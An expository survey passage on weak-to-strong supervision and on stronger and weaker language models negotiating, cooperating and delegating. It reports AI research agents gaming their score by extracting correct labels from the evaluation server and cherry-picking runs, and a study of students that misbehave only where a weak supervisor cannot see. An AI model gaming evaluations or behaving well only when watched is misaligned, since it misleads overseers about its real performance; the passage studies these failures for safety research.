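Averaging cannot remove a mistake that every possible teacher would make. Burns and colleagues tested how much the kind of mistake matters by comparing equally accurate sets of labels. When the errors were random, the student became much more accurate than its labels. But it hardly improved on a supervisor that used only some of the student's own features, so that the student could reproduce the supervisor's errors exactly.

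In a more extreme test, each question included the supervisor's answer, so the student could copy it without any reasoning. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence method.

A model trained on human labels could learn to give the answers its supervisor would give instead of the true ones, because language models learn from human writing and are likely to be good at predicting what people will say. In the main experiments, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did. Burns and colleagues warn that these results may be too optimistic, since their students had never had a reason to learn how small models go wrong.

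Too much training also makes a student copy its supervisor's mistakes. On the preference task, students with much weaker supervisors often improved and then got worse before they had seen all the examples once. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 0.05 on this task and about 0.15 on the language datasets, but finding that moment requires correct labels. Oh and colleagues saw the same pattern in their networks. A student could reach almost perfect accuracy while still disagreeing with some of the labels, but if training continued until it fit them all, it became about as inaccurate as its teacher.

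*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives upper and lower bounds on the student's error that support the same advice against excessive training. The bounds also depend on the teacher's calibration, which is how well its confidence matches its accuracy. If a teacher is calibrated, about 80% of the labels it gives with 80% confidence are correct, so the student can learn to give less weight to low-confidence labels.

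A student with more capacity than its supervisor is not necessarily a stronger reasoner. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested hundreds of saved versions of the Pythia and OLMo language models from different stages of pretraining. The students began to beat their supervisors only after enough pretraining. In the paper's theoretical model, a student without pretraining fails even with correct labels, while a pretrained student improves at first and then stops at a level that depends on the supervisor's bias.

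#### Rewriting the labels

The strong model could also improve the labels before training on them. In label refinement, it reads several questions with the weak model's answers, infers what kind of answer the task calls for, and writes new answers to train on. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in its mathematical model of the problem, neither refinement nor direct training on weak labels reaches the correct answers, even with unlimited data.

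They assume that a pretrained model has learned several ways of responding and that alignment should change how often it uses each. For example, the model might answer a math question by calculating carefully or by imitating a typical forum post. Training on a weak model's careful but flawed calculations makes the strong model calculate more often, but it also teaches it the flaws. Refinement avoids copying the flaws directly. But if training on the flawed examples leaves the model with a 10% chance of using the forum style, about one in ten of its new answers will be in that style, however many it writes.

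Somerstep and colleagues also describe an idealized procedure that reaches the correct answers in their model, so the methods, not just the weak labels, cause the remaining error. They acknowledge that the procedure may be impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning. In their test on grade-school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo learned no mathematical ability from weak models' solutions, and refinement did not match training on solutions by a more capable model.

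### Choosing when to rely on the weak supervisor

If some weak labels do harm, a student might do better to use them only where it doesn't know the answer. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, train a strong model this way:

1. They ask the strong model questions from another dataset that has correct answers, and train it to predict whether it knows the answer to a question.
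2. On the new task, the model estimates the probability that it knows each answer. If this is above 80%, it trains on its own answer.
3. Otherwise it uses the weak label, after adjusting it slightly toward the labels of similar questions.

The following comparison uses Qwen-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters, as the student. The datasets contain science questions (SciQ), yes-or-no questions about a text (BoolQ) and reading questions that require common sense (CosmosQA).

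| Supervisor | Dataset | PGR, all weak labels | PGR, confidence method | PGR, selective method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SciQ | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| GPT-2 | BoolQ | 0.04 | −0.11 | 0.15 |
| GPT-2 | CosmosQA | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-1.8B | SciQ | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Qwen-1.8B | BoolQ | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Qwen-1.8B | CosmosQA | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.45 |

The selective method beat four other methods in every case, although its lead over the best of them on BoolQ with the Qwen supervisor was less than 0.01. But it recovered less than half of the gap on BoolQ and CosmosQA. The student also used correct answers to learn to judge its own knowledge, and a real supervisor may not have such answers. These answers came from other datasets, and the skill carried over between datasets, but people can answer all the questions used.

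A student may also have several supervisors to choose from, and Li and Cai (2026) show in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that the most accurate one is not always the best. The student does best with the supervisor from which it inherits the least error. In the house-price example, suppose one supervisor has an error of 25, of which 24 depends on sellers' names, and another has an error of 4 that depends entirely on size. The student ignores names, so it inherits an error of only 1 from the first supervisor but 4 from the second, and therefore learns more from the less accurate supervisor.

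Agreement among the supervisors doesn't show which one is better for the student, because they may all make the same error. Li and Cai's theorems cover only simple students whose predictions depend linearly on the labels, and Li and Cai tested the theory only on artificial data. No one yet knows how often the most accurate supervisor is a bad choice in practice.

### AI agents that look for better methods

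Anthropic reported in April 2026 that AI agents had made rapid progress on this problem. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) used a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. The main task was to judge which of two chatbot answers was better. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, a total of 800 agent-hours, and reached 0.97. The computing cost about $18,000.

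The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum. They could submit a method's predictions to a server, which compared them with the correct labels and returned the PGR. The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached almost three times the human result. A fixed workflow also made them less successful because it kept them from quickly testing an idea before committing to it.

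#### A method the agents found

One of the simpler methods reached a PGR of 0.68. It works as follows:

1. The weak teacher labels every training example and gives its confidence in each label.
2. The student trains only on the half of the examples about which the teacher is most confident, and goes through them twice.
3. The same student then trains on all the examples, going through them three times. Its learning rate is half as high, so each example changes it less.

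If the teacher's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, the student first learns from its most reliable labels. In the last step it sees the harder examples too, but the smaller changes make it less likely to lose what it has learned. Burns and colleagues had tried keeping only the most confident labels. This helped when about 60% of the labels were correct but not when 70% to 80% were.

#### Tests on other tasks and a larger model

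The researchers applied two methods from the chat task to mathematics and programming, where the student judges whether a solution is correct. They allowed changes only to the methods' settings. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, the agents' best method reached a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in programming, where it scored about twice as high as the human-tuned methods. The other method reached 0.75 in mathematics but made the student worse at programming. It relied heavily on the student's judgments from before training, which were much less accurate for programs.

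A trial with Claude Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's production systems was less successful. The trial's method estimates how reliable the teacher is on each kind of example and combines this with the strong model's own prediction. Suppose the strong model gives answer A an 80% chance of being better, and the teacher, which is right 60% of the time on such examples, picks B. The combined probability for A is 0.8 × 0.4 / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6), or about 73%. The student trains on these probabilities, and the process repeats with the trained student's predictions.

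The improvement was 0.5 points, which is within the range of chance. Wen and colleagues think the method failed because the larger model's initial preferences between answers were too weak to correct the labels. They measured these preferences in only one simple way and suspect a better measurement might help. Anthropic's summary describes the method as the agents' most effective, but the full report gives its PGR on the chat task as 0.78, well below the best result.

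#### How the agents exploited the score

The agents also found ways to raise the PGR without improving the supervision. On math problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it bypassed the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. On programming tasks, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some repeated an experiment with many random starting points and kept the best result.

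Agents even extracted correct labels from the server. An agent would change its prediction for one example, leave the others as they were, and see whether the PGR went up. If it did, the new prediction was correct. Limiting submissions stopped these tricks only when the limit was very strict, about ten in hundreds of hours of work. The researchers had not predicted the tricks. They disqualified the entries they caught and recommend testing any method that agents discover on entirely new datasets.

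Even honest agents benefited from the server, because they could try a method, see its PGR and keep whatever worked. The 0.97 is therefore likely to be somewhat inflated, and the results in mathematics and programming are better evidence of how well the methods work elsewhere. The student in the winning method trained without correct labels, but the agents needed them to find the method, so a supervisor with no correct labels could not have run the search.

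The study is also an example of people relying on capable AI agents to do research. Wen and colleagues could still understand the agents' methods, and checking them took much less time than inventing them would have. They expect agents rewarded only for results to eventually produce methods that are hard for people to verify.

### Students that misbehave where the supervisor is ignorant

Most of these experiments assume that the student's mistakes come from bad labels. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) examines a worse possibility, which it calls weak-to-strong deception, where a strong student behaves well in areas its supervisor understands and badly in areas the supervisor doesn't. The paper studies training with two goals that can conflict, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and looks for cases where the student gives up one to score higher on the other.

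For example, a weak supervisor might recognize that one request is dangerous but miss the danger in another. A student that knows both are dangerous could refuse the first and answer the second, which would earn it a higher reward for helpfulness. The supervisor would see no mistakes in the student's behavior.

In the experiments, this behavior increased with the capability gap between the two models. A supervisor would want the opposite, since weak supervision is most needed when the gap is large. The student can behave this way without planning to deceive anyone. If training rewards helpfulness everywhere but penalizes harm only where the supervisor notices it, the student can learn from the rewards alone where harm goes unpenalized.

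An average score can hide this pattern. If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student scores 78%, the PGR is 0.9 whether the student's mistakes are scattered evenly or all occur where the supervisor couldn't recognize them.

### Whether the supervisor has a reason for trust

When researchers can measure PGR, a high value is a good reason to prefer the student's answers to the supervisor's on similar questions. It is a weaker reason to accept any particular answer, because a student with a PGR of 1 and a ceiling of 80% accuracy is still wrong one time in five.

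The PGR compares three scores, and calculating any of them requires correct answers. A supervisor without an answer key can measure only how often the student agrees with it. Suppose the supervisor would get 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, and the student disagrees with it on 30. With the same 70% agreement rate, the student could have 90 correct answers if the supervisor was wrong on all 30, or only 30 if the supervisor was right on all of them.

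Li and Cai prove that even unlimited unlabeled data may not settle which of the two is better. In their example, each case has three features, *u*, *z* and *v*, each equally likely to be 1 or −1. One supervisor's label is 2*u* + *z* + *v*. The student can't use *v*, so it learns to predict 2*u* + *z*. There are two possibilities for the true answer:

| | True answer is ½*u* + *v* | True answer is −½*u* − *v* |
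|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's mean squared error | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student's mean squared error | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| More accurate | Supervisor | Student |

The cases, the labels and the student's predictions are identical in both columns, so no test that uses only these can determine whether to trust the student, however much data it has. The misfit is also 1 in both columns, so it can't replace the PGR unless the supervisor already knows that the student can represent the truth.

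A modest number of correct labels can resolve this uncertainty. In Li and Cai's simulations, about 100 to 750 were enough to determine whether the student beat the supervisor in up to 256 comparisons at once, with a 10% chance of any mistake. But the correct labels have to be for the same kind of questions that the supervisor will rely on the student to answer.

When people can't judge the hard questions, labels will mostly come from easier ones. Burns and colleagues tested this in chess by training models on correct solutions to easy puzzles. The models improved on average and on puzzles somewhat harder than those they had trained on. On the hardest puzzles, they did no better than models without this training, and sometimes slightly worse. A supervisor who tested them only on easy puzzles would have seen an improvement without learning that it didn't extend to the hardest ones.

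A method that worked well on other tasks may also fail on a new one. The confidence method raised the median PGR to nearly 0.8 in the original experiments, but with GPT-2 and Qwen-14B it left the student less accurate than its supervisor on BoolQ. One of the agents' methods worked in mathematics but made results worse in programming. The supervisor would need some reason to think the new task resembles the ones where the method succeeded.

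Burns and colleagues list estimating a student's errors without labels as an open problem. They suggest looking for properties a good student should have, such as giving consistent answers when a question is reworded. Inconsistent answers show that something is wrong, but a student that had learned to predict its supervisor's opinions could be perfectly consistent. The supervisor can also get help checking individual answers, for instance from a debate or a trained verifier, and use the results as better labels.

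## What happens when stronger and weaker language models deal with each other

Language models of unequal strength can also meet as buyer and seller, as opponents in a game or as partners on a task. In one market experiment, an agent based on a small model sold a broken folding bicycle for $38, and one based on a larger model sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $65. The weaker agent cost the seller $27 and saved the buyer the same amount, so the choice of model only changed how the two people divided a fixed sum. If the weaker agent had failed to sell the bicycle, both people would have missed a deal that suited them. Experiments have to measure these two kinds of loss separately, because a model can be good at finding deals and bad at haggling.

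### Project Deal

The bicycle comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a week-long experiment that the company ran in December 2025 and published the following April. Sixty-nine employees in its San Francisco office took part, each with a budget of $100. In a short interview, they told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. The agents then posted items, made offers and closed deals on the company's messaging system without consulting anyone.

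Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once with the same people and belongings. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting the smallest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead. Participants did not know about this difference. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real, meaning that people exchanged the goods afterward. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

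This design let Anthropic compare results for the same person represented by each model, and for the same item traded by different models. In the mixed markets, Opus users completed about two more deals than Haiku users. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These differences are large given the median price of $12. The average participant in the real market made 2.7 sales and 2.7 purchases, so at that rate using Haiku would have cost a participant about $14.

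The price estimates cover only completed deals. Anthropic acknowledges that these estimates may overstate Opus's effect on prices if Opus agents were also better at finding good opportunities. The two extra deals are also hard to interpret, because when a Haiku agent failed to buy something, both sides may have lost a useful trade, or another agent may have bought the item instead.

Telling agents to bargain aggressively made no clear difference. Sellers who did so got about $6 more per item, but almost all of this came from their higher asking prices.

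### Whether people noticed the disadvantage

After the agents had finished, participants saw their results from all four markets but were not told which model had represented them. They rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). The average was 4.05 for deals made by Opus and 4.06 for deals made by Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results.

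These rankings are weak evidence that people noticed nothing. With only 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the difference to be statistically significant, so the survey could easily have missed a real preference. The participants were also ranking markets in which they got different goods, so someone might reasonably prefer the one where they paid a few dollars too much for something they really wanted.

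The fairness ratings are more informative. A used bicycle has no standard price, so both $38 and $65 can seem fair. The participants could compare their deals with those in the other markets, but an ordinary customer with one agent would see only the $38. That customer could be satisfied with every deal and still lose money on each one. The survey covered only the people, so it doesn't show whether Haiku could detect that it was getting worse terms.

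The market was also unusually friendly. The participants were colleagues who had volunteered and were spending the company's money, and some asked their agents to be nice. Businesses trading for profit would have more reason to seek out weak opponents, which could widen the price gap. But customers might check prices more carefully if they had more to lose.

### How capability affects the size and division of profits

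Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, studied a simulated trade in which they could calculate both the total profit and each side's share. A seller makes a product for 30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for 60. Only the buyer knows whether demand is high or low. The two agents take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, and both get nothing if they fail to agree within ten rounds. The quantity determines the total profit, and the payment determines only how they split it.

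In the main comparison, nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba each bargained with a copy of themselves 240 times:

| Models | Reached agreement | Share of possible profit achieved | Contracts that lost money for one side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three strongest | 100.0% | 98.9% | 0.0% |
| Three intermediate | 99.9% | 96.4% | 0.6% |
| Three weakest | 96.8% | 91.0% | 19.2% |

The weakest models left some of the possible profit unclaimed, but the strongest took longer to agree, averaging 3.25 rounds compared with 2.75. When Liang and Xu counted delay as a cost, the two groups achieved almost the same share of the possible profit, 65.3% and 65.4%.

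The loss-making contracts show that a weak model can accept a bad deal even when it has all the numbers it needs to calculate the loss. For example, a seller loses 100 if it accepts 1,400 for 50 units that cost 1,500 to make. The agents had instructions to reject such offers. A simple program could catch these errors, and Liang and Xu recommend automatic profit checks for weaker models. These checks would not help a seller that makes a smaller profit than it could have, which was the usual problem in Project Deal.

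#### Who gets the larger share

Capability predicted less reliably how the two sides divided the profit. When GPT-5.2 was the seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9% of the profit and the weaker GPT-5-mini got 35.2%. When GPT-5-mini sold to GPT-5.2 instead, the division shifted by about 17 percentage points, so the weaker model lost much more as a seller than as a buyer. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) reports a similar pattern in haggling over consumer goods, where the seller's model affected the price far more than the buyer's. In Project Deal, the weaker model's disadvantage was about the same in both roles.

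A capable model could still bargain poorly with other companies' models. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max achieved 98.7% of the possible profit when bargaining with a copy of itself. But when it sold to the leading OpenAI and Google models, it kept only 27% of the profit, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro kept 48% as a seller. Project Deal compared two models from one company, so its results may not apply to markets where agents come from several companies.

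The division depended most on how patient each agent was told to be. This seems to conflict with Project Deal, where aggressive instructions had little effect. A likely reason is that Liang and Xu's instructions changed how much each agent lost by waiting, and both sides knew these amounts. An instruction to bargain hard changes an agent's manner but gives the other side no new reason to concede.

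### When both sides miss a gain

When a deal has several terms, both sides can often gain by trading concessions. For example, a buyer who needs fast delivery can offer a higher price to a seller who cares mostly about money. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave agents information about what the other side valued. The agents understood it accurately but didn't reliably use it to get better deals, and the final terms depended heavily on the opening offers. Requiring the agents to state each exchange of concessions before making an offer did not make the agreements more efficient.

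Models with identical interests can still fail to reach an outcome that benefits them both. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) gave two agents maps of the same maze, each with about half of the squares hidden. The agents had to agree on every move. A pair scored 1 for reaching the goal, and less the farther from it they stopped. Nearly all of the 32 models did worse when paired with a copy of themselves than when working alone with both maps.

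OpenAI's o3 did worse with the smaller, weaker GPT-4.1 mini than with a copy of itself, although it could veto any bad move. The pair scored 0.77 when o3 sent the first message and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. In the examples Davidson and colleagues describe, o3 began by defining a coordinate system and asking for the information it lacked. When GPT-4.1 mini began less clearly, o3 partly copied its style and planned only the next few moves.

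A single opening message from the strong model, o3, substantially improved the results, even if a weak model then took its place. Bringing in o3 later helped less the longer two weak models had already been talking. This makes it cheaper to combine unequal models, since the expensive one may be needed for only one message.

In a prisoner's dilemma, the players would do better if both cooperated, but each has a reason to defect. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models of different sizes, and all of them defected in single-round dilemmas. Cooperation increased the most when players could sign contracts with payments that depended on their moves, or when they could let a mediator with a publicly known rule choose for them. Repeated play worked much less well when partners kept changing.

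With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs given earlier, a contract could require a player that defects against a cooperator to pay the cooperator 3. The defector would then earn 2 instead of 5, which is less than the 3 it would get by cooperating. The cooperator would get 3 instead of 0. Cooperation would be the best choice whatever the other player did, so a weak model wouldn't have to predict a stronger one. It would only have to understand the contract and rely on someone to enforce it.

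### When models read each other's strategies

Language models can also write programs to play for them and show each other the code. Unlike modal agents, they usually judge what a program will do without a formal proof. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) asked models to predict whether each of 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. When they reasoned step by step, a Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion parameters was right 75.1% of the time and one with 72 billion was right 83.8% of the time. When the researchers scrambled the names in the code, the smaller model's accuracy fell by 9.5 percentage points to 65.6%, while the larger model's fell by 5 points to 78.8%.

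Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had models write programs to play games against each other, then read the opponent's last program and revise their own. They told some agents to avoid deception and others to deceive when it helped. The deceptive agents exploited the cooperative ones only moderately. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents soon switched from programs that analyzed the opponent's code to simple rules based on past moves, such as versions of tit-for-tat. All the agents used the same model, Kimi K2, so these games don't show what happens when one player understands code better than the other.

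*GENSTRAT* (2026) tested models against fixed programs, which they could read first in some games. For five games, the researchers could calculate the best reply and score each model from 0 (worst possible play) to 1 (best). Seeing the program raised GPT-5.4's score from 0.81 to about 1, but the weaker Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.53 either way. The estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that seeing an opponent's program mainly helps models strong enough to use it. Greater transparency increased cooperation in simulations by Duclaux and colleagues, but between unequal models it could also make the weaker one easier to exploit.

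*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) uses strategies written in ordinary language rather than as programs. One player reads another's strategy and decides whether to split a sum equally or keep it all. Claude Opus 4.6 interpreted nine such strategies and made every decision. A strategy that shares only with players that would share with it scored highest, while always sharing and always taking came last.

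Two copies of the winning strategy face the same circular problem as two FairBots, but Claude could conclude without a proof that they would share. The interpreter could misunderstand a strategy, though. In Glass's scoring, a player loses about five times as much when someone wrongly refuses to share with it as when it shares with someone unnecessarily, so a cooperative player has a strong reason to make its strategy easy for even a weak interpreter to understand. However, one model interpreted all the strategies, so the results compare strategies, not models of different strength.

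### When a strong model delegates to a weaker one

Experiments on delegation provide the best evidence on how stronger models rely on weaker ones. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) had AI agents answer questions using a collection of files. The researchers added false records alongside the genuine ones, with signs that a careful reader could notice. A strong model either read the files itself or sent another model to read them and report back.

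They used two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, as well as a simpler system of their own. In Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 delegated to Claude Haiku 4.5. In Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol delegated to the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra. The table shows how often the strong model gave the false answer:

| System | Strong model reads the files | Weaker model reads them | Equally strong model reads them |
|---|---|---|---|
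| Claude Code | 1 of 180 | 20 of 180 | 0 of 180 |
| Codex | 0 of 180 | 44 of 180 | 1 of 180 |
| Researchers' own system | 0 of 540 | 553 of 900 | 11 of 540 |

Delegating to an equally strong model caused few errors, so the main problem was that the model reading the files was weak. Haiku accepted the false record 22 times when it worked alone on the same questions, and Terra did so 58 times. The strong models therefore prevented few of these errors. With another kind of false record, Haiku was wrong 136 times alone and 75 times when it reported to Opus. Opus was wrong only once when it read the files itself.

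These results concern false records that the strong model could recognize. Some other kinds of false records usually fooled it even when it read the files itself, so delegation could not make it much more likely to be fooled.

#### Why the errors got through

The weaker model's reports often left out the warning signs. In the test where Haiku was wrong 136 times on its own, Opus noted a suspicious omission in the false record all 180 times it read the files itself, but Haiku's reports mentioned it only 96 times. Opus still gave the false answer in 21 of those 96 cases. It also used its tools about half as often when it delegated, so it may have checked less. Wang and Mannby treat this explanation as a hypothesis because they did not vary the amount of checking separately.

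A strong model's trust also depends on how a claim reaches it. Models accepted the same false report 85% of the time when it came as the result of delegated work and 46% of the time when it came as a message from another agent. In a test of 18 models, those least likely to abandon a correct answer because of another model's unsupported claim tended to be the most likely to believe a false document. Claude Sonnet 5 never accepted the unsupported claim but always accepted the document. The much weaker GPT-4o mini accepted the claim 34% of the time and the document 11% of the time.

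#### What the strong model needs to check

In a simulated test, five models had to rely on another agent's conclusion without seeing its source. When that agent had accepted a falsehood, the models repeated it in 751 of 757 cases. They had no other information, so this is not evidence of poor judgment. When they also received the original record, they made no errors in 780 cases.

The strong model may not have to repeat all of the work. In a smaller test with 40 questions per condition, the system made 15 errors without a verifier, 3 with a verifier that required a quotation from the original record, and 1 with a verifier that was told only that the files might be unreliable.

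A model that takes over a task can also inherit errors from the one that started it. In one test in *The Delegation Danger Band* (2026), agents received notes from earlier work that included both an outdated conclusion and its correction. The outdated conclusion still reduced the accuracy of a model with 1.7 billion parameters by 26 percentage points, but it did not harm models with 4 and 8 billion. When the correction was missing, every model tested lost accuracy, by 33 to 78 points. Greater strength helped only when the notes included the correction.

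### When a team overrules its strongest member

A strong model can also do worse by compromising with weaker partners than by working alone. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had teams of four models discuss a question for four rounds and then vote. On the MATH-500 mathematics test, teams of unequal models scored 63.0%, while their best member alone scored 73.5%. On four other tests, the teams scored at most two points below their best member.

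When the researchers told the team which model had the most expertise on each question, its score rose to 75% on MATH-500. On three of the other tests, it beat the best single model by 5 to 8 points. Identifying that expert required the answer key, so a team in ordinary use couldn't do this. The largest loss reported for these five tests, 41.1%, is measured against an ideal team that always follows a member with the correct answer. On the same test, the actual team scored 28%, only one point below the best single model.

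In another experiment, teams of language models ranked 15 items by their usefulness to survivors of a yacht fire. One member, the expert, had information from the official solution. The teams' errors were 55.6% larger than the expert's errors when it worked alone, and telling the other members who the expert was did not help. During discussion, the others often proposed a compromise between the expert's ranking and their own. In two of the three ranking tasks, teams did worse the more the expert gave way. The expert had better information rather than stronger reasoning, but a stronger reasoner could lose its advantage in the same way.

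The habit of compromising also gave the teams some protection. When the researchers instructed one member to sabotage the ranking, the results got only slightly worse. A team that deferred to its supposed expert would make better use of a good one but have no protection if the expert was the saboteur.
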